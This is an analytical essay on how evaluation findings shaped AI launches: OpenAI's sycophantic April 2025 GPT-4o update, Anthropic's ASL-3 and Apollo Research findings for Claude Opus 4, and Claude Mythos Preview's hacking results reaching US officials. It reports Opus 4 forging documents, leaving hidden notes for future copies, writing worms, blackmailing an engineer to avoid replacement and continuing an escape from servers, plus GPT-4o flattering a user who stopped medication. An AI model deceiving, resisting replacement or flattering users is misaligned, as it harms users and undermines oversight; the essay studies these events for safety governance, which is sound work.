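OpenAI also does red teaming, but only for frontier models and risky new products, and it tests only frontier models for catastrophic abilities. It considered this update subtle and did not announce it in advance.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from the New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it went too far in prolonging conversations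 and praising the user.

OpenAI's leaders therefore had to weigh good scores and happy users against the testers' unease. OpenAI describes the question as whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update and now calls that the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained at once. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Others posted more worrying exchanges. In one, described in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth. On Sunday OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version,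 which took about 24 hours.

After the testers' warning about HH came true in public, OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known as GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was also sycophantic, though less so. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. Going back further would have meant losing the March gains in math, science and coding.

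### Why the testers' doubts counted for so little

If someone approving the launch had asked how bad the problem was, the testers would have had no number to give. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, even though sycophancy violated its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. With a similar one, OpenAI's testers could have reported how much more often HH flattered people than the version it was replacing.

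The testers had not named a harm either. A model that feels slightly off might be annoying, or it might encourage a sick person to stop taking medicine, and an executive would treat these problems very differently. OpenAI's researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. So the testers' remark looked like a matter of taste, especially as some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

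The two accounts differ on how vague the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, but three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both could be true if staff used the word on Slack but left it out of their test reports. If the employees are right, staff had identified the problem as sycophancy before the launch, and OpenAI's phrase "slightly off" understates their warning.

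Even then, nobody who worried about sycophancy had the power to stop the update. The favorable numbers had more powerful support. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and his product team had come to treat how often people returned to the chatbot as an important measure of success. The public still doesn't know who gave the final approval. Georgetown Law's brief, by four former chief technologists and AI officials of US government agencies, lists this among its open questions.

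Simon Willison, in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers' vibe checks. That criticism is fair, but the results did not really contradict the testers' concerns. The offline tests covered other qualities, and the A/B tests measured whether people liked the model, so a flattering model would tend to do well. OpenAI had no test results showing a sycophancy problem because it had not tested for one, and it took their absence as a sign that the update was fine.

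Google launched Bard even though its reviewers had put their concerns in writing and their group had already documented specific harms from chatbots, including false information and emotional attachment. A measure and a named harm might have helped OpenAI's testers, but neither company had a rule that required a delay after this kind of finding. In Gennai's view, Google's reviewers were not even supposed to recommend one. It was much easier to go ahead with the launch, just as it was easier for American cities to carry on as before than to adopt changes for which they had no routine.

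### How much a vague warning is worth

Bayes' rule is one way to weigh a tester's impression against a set of good scores. The numbers below are invented because OpenAI has not published how often its testers object to an update or how often they are right.

Suppose 5 percent of updates are harmful in some way that the standard tests miss. Testers say that something feels off in 60 percent of the harmful updates and in 15 percent of the harmless ones. When they raise a flag, the chance that the update is harmful becomes:

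> (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.15) = 0.030 / 0.1725 ≈ 17 percent

The update is still probably fine. But the risk has more than tripled, on the strength of a remark that nobody could quantify.

The A/B test then shows that users like the update. This is reassuring only if users are less likely to like a harmful update than a harmless one. If they like 80 percent of each, the risk stays at 17 percent. But they may well like harmful updates more if the harm is flattery. If they liked 95 percent of harmful updates and 80 percent of harmless ones, the good result would raise the risk slightly, to 20 percent.

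Some evidence suggests that people reward flattery. Georgetown Law cites 2023 research by Anthropic, based on 266 common misconceptions, in which preference models, which learn from human judgments, often favored a well-written sycophantic answer over a more accurate one. A rise in daily visits also cannot show that a model is good for its users. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that the use did the damage, because unhappy people may talk to chatbots more.

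Small A/B tests are also bad at finding rare harms. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI sampled conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users. That is about 560,000 people across ChatGPT, but only about seven in a test of 10,000. Even if all seven gave thumbs-down ratings, the average would barely change.

A direct test for sycophancy would have been far more useful, because either result might have settled the argument. Suppose 70 percent of harmful updates fail the test, 10 percent of harmless ones do, and its errors are unrelated to the testers' errors. After a flag from the testers, a failed test would raise the estimated risk from 17 to about 60 percent, and a pass would lower it to about 7 percent.

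Without such a test, OpenAI had to weigh the damage from a delay against the damage from launching a harmful update. Suppose a delay would reveal the problem and let engineers fix it. With the flag, the risk of harm is 17 percent, so waiting is the better choice if a harmful launch would do more than about six times as much damage as a delay. Without the flag, the risk is 5 percent and the launch would have to do more than 20 times as much damage. If a delay would uncover the problem only half the time, the threshold with the flag rises from about six times to about twelve.

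For the April update, D was probably small. OpenAI hadn't announced it, so few customers could have been waiting for it. H is harder to estimate. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but OpenAI undid the update within days. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. Not all of these cases belong in H, because HH was live for only a few days and sycophancy in other versions lasted for months. Even so, a few days of bad advice to so many people could easily have done more than six times as much harm as a week's delay.

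### The cost of blocking on every impression

The same figures also give OpenAI a defense. Of 1,000 updates, testers would flag about 173, and only 30 of those would be harmful. A company that blocked every flagged update would delay more than 140 good ones, some of which would fix errors or make the model safer. It would still release 20 harmful updates that testers missed.

Real testers may be less discerning than these invented ones. People who know a model well often dislike any change to it, which may partly explain the unease about tone and style at OpenAI. If testers felt that something was off in 40 percent of harmless updates, their flag would raise the estimated risk of harm only from 5 to about 7 percent, and waiting would be worthwhile only if the harm were at least about 14 times as bad as the delay.

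The testers' warning about this GPT-4o update may have looked weaker at the time than it does in hindsight. OpenAI described it because the launch went wrong. The company released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and it has not disclosed whether testers felt the same unease about the others. If some tester objects before every launch, an objection is almost no help in predicting which launches will go wrong. OpenAI could check how well testers' doubts predict problems by recording each tester's verdict before release and comparing it with what users report a month later.

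A company can also respond to a flag with a short investigation instead of blocking the launch or ignoring the concern. This is much less disruptive than an open-ended delay, so it is justified at a much lower level of risk. OpenAI could have asked the uneasy testers for their ten worst examples, or had other staff compare answers from the old and new versions without knowing which was which. Its Safety Advisory Group can already order a "deep dive" when it is unsure about a dangerous capability, but in April 2025 there was no comparable process for doubts about a model's personality. Users made the problem obvious in about two days, so reading the model's answers more closely for a few days might have been enough to catch it.

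### OpenAI's new launch rule

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised better training, more guardrails for honesty and more user testing before deployment. In a longer account that same week, it also promised to explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch, and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block one. It said it would block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase, in which interested users would try some models early and give direct feedback.

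This reverses the decision on HH, at least on paper. A tester's impression can now count against a launch without a score to support it. OpenAI did not specify how strong the impression must be, how many testers must share it, or who decides. An executive who wanted to launch could therefore follow the rule and still conclude that the testers' doubts were too slight.

OpenAI has kept the part of its promise about measurement. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three months later, includes a sycophancy test in which lower scores are better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons at length 0.040. In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers less often than GPT-4o did, by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users. These are large improvements, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If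 the same grader produced the test results, the models may partly have learned to satisfy the grader. The card's section on sycophancy gives no score at which OpenAI would have withheld GPT-5.

In October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI added test sets for emotional reliance and mental health. It could now measure harms that testers had been unable to name in April. It reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. By September 2026, OpenAI had described an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that could block even internal use of a model. It cancelled the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor results in alignment tests, so bad behavior can now stop a release at OpenAI.

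All this evidence concerns behavior that OpenAI can measure. The harder part of its promise covers launches where the scores are good and users are pleased, but a few experienced testers remain uneasy. There appears to be no public record of OpenAI holding back such a launch, though it may have postponed one without announcing it. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had neither published technical details of its fixes nor arranged for independent verification.

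Commercial pressure to favor what users like has continued. In October 2025, Turley told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees who spoke to the Times. A linked memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI took account of users who missed GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that people could now choose how friendly and enthusiastic the chatbot should be. None of this breaks the promise, because a model can be warm without being sycophantic. But some users begged Altman not to shut GPT-4o down, and a similar model would probably do very well in an A/B test today.

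## How written reports and a preset threshold shaped the release of Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a written rule required the company to act on some of the model's test results. Google's reviewers of Bard and OpenAI's testers of the April 2025 GPT-4o update had no such rule to back their doubts. Anthropic's rule covered findings about biological weapons but not findings about deception, even though the outside evaluator that reported the deception advised Anthropic not to deploy the version it had tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes both sets of findings.

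### What ASL-3 required

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All its earlier models had run under ASL-2, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests and guarding them against opportunistic theft. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic measured that help against what the same people could do with the tools available in 2023.

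Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the two halves of the standard. The first covers misuse by customers. Anthropic trained separate language models, called classifiers, to monitor what users type and what Claude answers and block dangerous material as it appears. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that reliably get past a model's defenses. Experts had told Anthropic that a weapon maker would need help over many exchanges, so a jailbreak that worked only once would be of little use. Anthropic also reviewed conversations afterwards, paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, and exempted vetted customers with legitimate work. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

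The second half protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who had them could run the model without any filters. ASL-3 had to stop criminals, terrorist groups and most other attackers, but not a state that specifically targeted Anthropic. The company added more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are so large that copying them out at that speed would take a long time. Another control requires a second person to approve each request for access.

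### The biology tests

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested several versions of each model, including some without safety training, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. The team's report used the best score any version achieved.

The most direct test was an uplift trial. Anthropic has explained that a quiz cannot show whether a model's knowledge is useful in practice, and that the fair comparison is with the internet, which anyone can use. Groups of 8 to 10 people, hired through two contracting firms, had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25 percent, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, about two and a half times the control group's average.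 Each average had a margin of 13 points. Every participant still made critical errors, so the scores are not probabilities of getting a weapon.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* compared seven AI companies and listed a trial of this kind only at Anthropic. Anthropic also ran cheaper tests.

| Test | Line Anthropic set | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times adds significant risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
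| First long virology task | Below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Bioweapons knowledge | Better than experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Evading DNA screening | A working design that also gets past the screening | Not reached | Not reached |
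| General laboratory biology | Human level on all four parts | Three of four | Near human level |

Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also spent three days questioning the models. They thought that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but that its mistakes would stop many attackers. Several outside red teams told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested.

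These results are mixed. Opus 4 scored above the upper threshold on one virology task but fell well short on the knowledge questions, which graders scored inconsistently. The image questions were not informative because an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already outscored the experts on them.

In the uplift trial, Opus 4's gain stayed below 2.8 times, the limit Anthropic considered acceptable, but Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". This was a sensible reading of such a small trial. An average of 70 percent instead of 63 would have reached the limit. Even on the favorable assumption that the 13-point margins describe the spread among participants, the 95 percent range for the gain runs from about 1.8 to 3.6 times, so the trial could not show whether Opus 4 was above or below the limit.

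The upper threshold was flawed in a different way, because no model could have reached a fivefold gain. The control group scored 25 percent, so even perfect plans from everyone who used Claude would have been only a fourfold gain. Anthropic gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative, but if that means 80 percentage points, it was also out of reach. In practice, the trial could help to rule out a dangerous level of uplift but could not confirm one.

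### Why "could not rule out" was enough

The red team's report went to a separate group at Anthropic, the Alignment Stress Testing team, which wrote a critique. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer received both documents and decided to put Opus 4 under ASL-3 and keep Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. They also concluded that Opus 4 was far from needing ASL-4, the next level up, which concerned help to state weapons programs.

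According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's policy required stronger safeguards for a model that reached a threshold, and also for one that it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. Anthropic called ASL-3 for Opus 4 a "precautionary, provisional action" because it had not determined that the model needed it, but the decision was less voluntary than that phrase suggests. Because the policy covered unclear results, Anthropic's executives did not have to argue about whether 2.53 was close enough to 2.8 to matter.

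The effect of the tests on Opus 4 is harder to determine. Anthropic had published its plans for ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, which had improved somewhat on the biology tests, the company decided to put the new protections on its next top model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. Anthropic acknowledges that it wanted to be ready in time and to start learning from mistakes. Opus 4 would therefore very probably have launched under ASL-3 even with milder results. The earlier findings on Sonnet 3.7 and the general trend mattered most. The tests on Opus 4 gave Anthropic a reason to keep the protections on and not to move up to ASL-4.

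This is roughly how such policies were supposed to work. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 essay by someone who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, describes thresholds as "forcing functions" that push a company to build protections before it needs them. In that sense, the threshold influenced Anthropic months before anyone tested Opus 4. Because the classifiers were already built, executives could accept an alarming result without postponing the launch.

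When Anthropic repeated its harmful biology requests with the ASL-3 safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful response that Opus 4 had given without them. These requests were simple, though. Determined outsiders had found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic says it knows how to fix them.

### Apollo Research's advice

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, to look for problems that its own staff might miss, and gave it an early version of Opus 4. Apollo tested the model for sabotage and deception in invented situations, most of which included instructions to pursue a goal "at any cost". Apollo found more strategic deception than in any other leading model it had studied. The model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write computer worms. It sometimes kept up the deception when questioned.

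Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. But the model deceived "at such high rates" that Apollo advised against deploying it, either to customers or inside Anthropic.

Anthropic largely agreed with the findings. Its staff had seen similar behavior, and it called the increase since Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning". It mostly blamed the fact that early versions were far too obedient to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. One version, told to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, tried to find weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic then discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the data and changed its training in several other ways, because it did not think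 the omission was the only cause.

Tests showed some of the improvement. Early versions nearly always complied when a system prompt told them to help sell sham medical products, while the final version did so about as rarely as earlier Claude models. However, Anthropic itself thought that obedience accounted for Apollo's findings "largely but not entirely".

Anthropic released Opus 4 without results from repeating Apollo's tests on the finished model, though that was the obvious next step. It relied instead on its own audits, in which an AI agent poses as a user and probes the model. Based on these audits, it judged that the final version would behave roughly like other models already in use.

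Other results in the same document give some reason for doubt. In one scenario, Opus 4 learned that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair. Even when told that its replacement shared its values, it threatened to expose him in 84 percent of runs, and it did this more often than earlier models. Anthropic had deliberately left it no other way to avoid replacement. The final version would also generally continue an escape from Anthropic's servers if it believed it had already begun one, because the company had added training against this only very late. These scenarios were extreme and artificial, and Anthropic found the model's behavior in ordinary use much more reassuring. They also differ from Apollo's, so the results do not contradict Anthropic's judgment. But Apollo already had its tests, and rerunning them would have taken much less work than designing new ones.

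Outside scrutiny of the released model came later. In October 2025, Anthropic completed a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4, with a review by METR attached (Anthropic, 2025).

### What the rule and the reports contributed

| | Biology results | Apollo's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Who found it | Anthropic's red team, with outside experts | An outside evaluator under contract |
| Form | Internal report with a written critique | Summary of findings with a recommendation |
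| Rule set in advance | Stronger safeguards unless Anthropic could show the model was well below the threshold | None |
| What changed | ASL-3 for Opus 4 | Training, before release |
| Evidence that the finding caused it | Weak for the tests on Opus 4, since Anthropic had already planned ASL-3; better for those on Sonnet 3.7 | Mixed, since staff had noticed the same fault |

Apollo's warning was much clearer than the unease of OpenAI's testers about GPT-4o. Apollo named the behavior, compared it with that of other models and recommended what to do. Anthropic took the warning seriously and did not release the version that Apollo had tested. But the warning came with no procedure for deciding when the problem was fixed. Anthropic could decide that its repairs had worked without asking Apollo to check them, whereas after the biology results it had to either show that the model was safe enough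 or add protections.

Anthropic's policy gave little guidance on Apollo's finding about what the model tends to do, because the policy's thresholds were about what a model can do. The policy required a written case about misaligned goals only once a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the Anthropic researchers surveyed all agreed that Opus 4 could not. This was also the company's first broad assessment of a model's alignment, which it called a pilot, so it is not surprising that no pass mark existed.

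The written format helped in both cases, but in different ways. For the biology results, it let a second team criticize the first and gave the two officers scores to compare with thresholds already set in writing. It also lets outsiders see that 2.53 is less than 2.8 and that a fivefold gain was impossible.

In Apollo's case, the public benefited most, because Anthropic published the advice against deployment in its own launch document even though it could embarrass the company. The recommendation from Bard's reviewers is known only through anonymous sources. Still, Anthropic controlled how Apollo's advice was presented. The published summary gives no rates, so readers cannot tell what "such high rates" means, and Anthropic's explanation follows immediately. That explanation addresses the release but not Apollo's advice against using the early version inside the company.

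### The company as its own examiner

Anthropic wrote the threshold, designed or commissioned most of the tests, chose the pass marks and decided what the results meant. A company that stands to gain from a launch has an obvious incentive to favor release at each of these steps. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay posted the day Opus 4 came out, points out that safety policies like Anthropic's are voluntary and that the United States has no binding rules for the most advanced models.

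In 2025, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons* also questioned whether the evidence supported the ASL-3 decision. It showed that most of the published multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology had quickly become too easy, as AI systems went from below expert level in early 2023 to well above it. A test that every new model passes can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from one that is only knowledgeable. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, later in 2025, drew a similar complaint that Anthropic's conclusions were probably right but its published evidence supported them only weakly.

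Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stronger safeguards despite being unsure it needed them, which counts against any suggestion that the company had rigged the result. Its treatment of Sonnet 4 is more awkward. That model scored above 50 percent on both virology tasks, so neither task ruled out ASL-3, and Anthropic's own scheme called for additional evaluation. The uplift trial for Sonnet 4 used an earlier version that was probably less capable. Anthropic kept the model at ASL-2, noting that it remained below the threshold for ruling ASL-3 in. This was a looser standard than the one applied to Opus 4, which received stronger safeguards because Anthropic could not rule the danger out. The expert red teamers did find Sonnet 4 clearly weaker, so the decision may well have been correct, but it shows how much discretion the company had.

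Anthropic had also adjusted the rules shortly before the release. On March 31, 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it developed a model at the level below. On May 14, in the month of the launch, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons in its changelog. Anthropic argued that capability thresholds do not come in neat levels, and that the main biological danger was many people getting unguarded access, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from an employee's theft. Both arguments are reasonable, but it is hard to trust a standard that a company relaxes just before it has to meet it.

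Anthropic replies that tests fixed in advance can miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and that the best tests change too often for the board to approve each one. In October 2024, version 2.0 of its policy therefore replaced preset tests with a requirement to argue that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. Anthropic also says it cannot publish everything because some results would help an attacker, but it shows its complete weapons assessment to outside testing partners. In 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.

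These replies explain why a company might want discretion, but they do not show that the company is the right body to exercise it, and Anthropic does not really claim that it is. In its current policy, Anthropic argues that outside bodies should ideally decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. No established organisation does this yet, so for now Anthropic judges its own models and asks others to comment.

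### How far the threshold still binds

Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite ended its unconditional promise to pause but left the ASL-3 protections in place. Anthropic commits to keeping safeguards at least as strong as these, whatever its competitors do, for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. It no longer lists the controls that future levels will require, because it found such lists too rigid, and instead describes the argument that a developer should be able to make.

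Anthropic's firmest remaining promises to delay a model apply to "highly capable" models, its term for those past its threshold for automating AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will hold back its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic concedes that both conditions depend on knowing a lot about other companies. In the more likely case, where several companies are close in capability and some are careless, it makes no such promise, though it says it would still strongly consider a pause.

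Even the meaning of this threshold has changed. A July 2026 revision clarified that Anthropic would not treat it as crossed if AI was dramatically speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing. The aim is to detect runaway self-improvement, which such a case might not be. But this means that a finding of enormous AI help with research would not be enough by itself to cross the threshold.

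GovAI welcomed the new Risk Reports for adding transparency but noted that they still rely largely on the company's own reporting. It worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3 in February 2026, but that its process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for later models.

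A finding like Apollo's would now fall under the policy. One of the thresholds concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and Anthropic promises to describe its models' tendencies and its monitoring in each Risk Report. It has not promised to let an evaluator who finds a serious fault test the repaired model before release.

Anthropic now applies the biology threshold almost routinely. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, and applies ASL-3 protections, though it still does not claim to have proved that the model has this ability. When it released Claude Mythos 5.1 the same month, it wrote that it was difficult to be fully confident that any model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic has thus continued to use the rule it applied provisionally to Opus 4, although nobody has established whether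 the danger is real.

In 2026, Anthropic faced the harder question of whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, and decided that Opus 5.5 could not. Expert red teamers found that the model struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers by relying on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that a user without the right expertise would miss. Anthropic still gave it broader biology safeguards than the lower threshold required, restricting some research that could be used for good or harm. As with Opus 4, the company added these safeguards before it had concluded that the model needed them.

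Anthropic had already reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1. That model did modestly better than its predecessors on automated tests, but expert red teamers still found it weak at producing new ideas and at strategic judgment.

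## How test results on Claude Mythos Preview reached the White House

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because testing had shown that it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. No written rule required Anthropic to do so. Within weeks, the Treasury secretary was warning bank chiefs about the model, the vice president was speaking by phone with the heads of AI companies, and the White House was considering an executive order, although the administration had spent the previous year dismissing such warnings.

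### What the tests found

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on February 24. The company's usual cybersecurity tests were too easy for it. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the hacking challenges that Anthropic ran from one public set, in all ten attempts at each. Researchers therefore asked it to look for unreported flaws in real software. A model cannot have memorised the answer to such a task, and somebody can then fix the flaws it finds.

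According to Anthropic's April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

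The severity of most of these flaws is partly an extrapolation. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that expert contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports by hand. The contractors gave 89 percent of the flaws the same severity rating as the model did, and came within one level on 98 percent. If the model's remaining ratings are as accurate, more than a thousand other flaws are critical. But Anthropic sends the most severe-looking reports to its checkers, so the 198 may not be typical.

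Over 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched on April 7, and Anthropic could not describe those without helping attackers. For some of them, it published cryptographic hashes of its reports so readers could later confirm that the reports had existed. An official who heard about the findings that month had to take most of them on trust.

Comparisons with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, were easier to judge. The last two rows of the table come from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

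| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Turning known Firefox flaws into working attacks | 2 successes in several hundred attempts | 181 successes |
| Reproducing known flaws in open-source software, 1,507 tasks | 67% | 83% |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company | 16 steps | 22 steps |
| Completing that simulated attack | Never | 3 runs out of 10 |

Mythos Preview also solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could do before April 2025.

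These results are impressive but narrower than they look. Almost every success against Firefox relied on the same two flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's defenses. AISI's simulated company had no security staff defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. With three complete runs out of ten, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Still, no earlier model had completed the simulation, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Outside testers, whom Anthropic does not name, found that the model could not discover any new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date test environment.

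### A restricted release that no rule required

Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use it only for cybersecurity. The company offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected other developers to have similar models before long, and wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as they could before then.

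Anthropic states in the system card that this decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The thresholds in that policy concerned chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, and the company judged the catastrophic risk from all of them to be low. The result for Mythos Preview was much clearer than the one for Claude Opus 4, but executives had to work out how to respond without a rule like the one that had prescribed the response to the earlier result.

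There is fairly good evidence that the findings led Anthropic to restrict the model's release. The company had never before published a system card for a model without making it generally available, and the restrictions closely match the danger the testers described. However, the only account of the motive comes from Anthropic, and the decision also brought the company a great deal of attention.

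### Private briefings, then the banks

Anthropic told Platformer (*Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*) that it had briefed senior US officials before announcing the project. The agencies it briefed included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power plants, banks and other essential services, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office.

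Anthropic was fighting the government in court when it brought officials this alarming finding. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A judge had blocked the designation while the case went on, but the dispute still gave officials a reason to distrust Anthropic.

On April 7, the day Anthropic publicly announced Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the chair of the Federal Reserve, called bank chiefs to the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims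 Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

The date suggests the private briefings mattered more than the published documents. Anthropic's system card, almost 250 pages long, came out the same day, and AISI had not yet published its evaluation. Bessent almost certainly learned about the model from a briefing, or from someone who had attended one.

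This meeting is also the clearest case of an official acting on the Mythos findings, because it had no other known purpose. But it took little effort, since the Treasury regularly deals with banks, many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry event, and nobody had to change a rule. The American cities that tested new letters also acted fastest when they could use an existing routine.

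In April, Vice President JD Vance had a call with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, Google and Microsoft, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Sarkari Forms republished as *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*. Vance told them that models like Mythos could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments were not equipped to cope. "We all need to work together on this," he said. The Journal's sources said a White House briefing had helped alarm him.

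Accounts conflict on when Vance's call took place. Heise's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*, citing CNBC, places a call by Vance and Bessent about a week before the launch. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* places Vance's call in the same week as a report that unauthorised users had reached Mythos through an outside contractor, which would put it after the launch. There may have been two calls. If CNBC is right, the private briefings had reached the vice president before the public knew about Project Glasswing. If the call came later, other things could have prompted it, including the press coverage and the unauthorised access.

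Government officials received the warning before they had the means to act on it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 21 that CISA had been briefed but did not have the model. The agency got access only around the beginning of June, and the White House had still not set clear terms for using it, according to Defense One (2026). Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026) reported that Anthropic briefed the technology chiefs of federal agencies on May 7 and 8, and members of the House Homeland Security Committee about a week later. Meanwhile, the administration asked Anthropic not to extend access to more companies.

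### An order cancelled and then signed

By early May, the White House was considering an order on formal oversight of the most advanced models. Hassett compared the process he expected to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new drugs. Allies of the administration objected that this would slow American companies.

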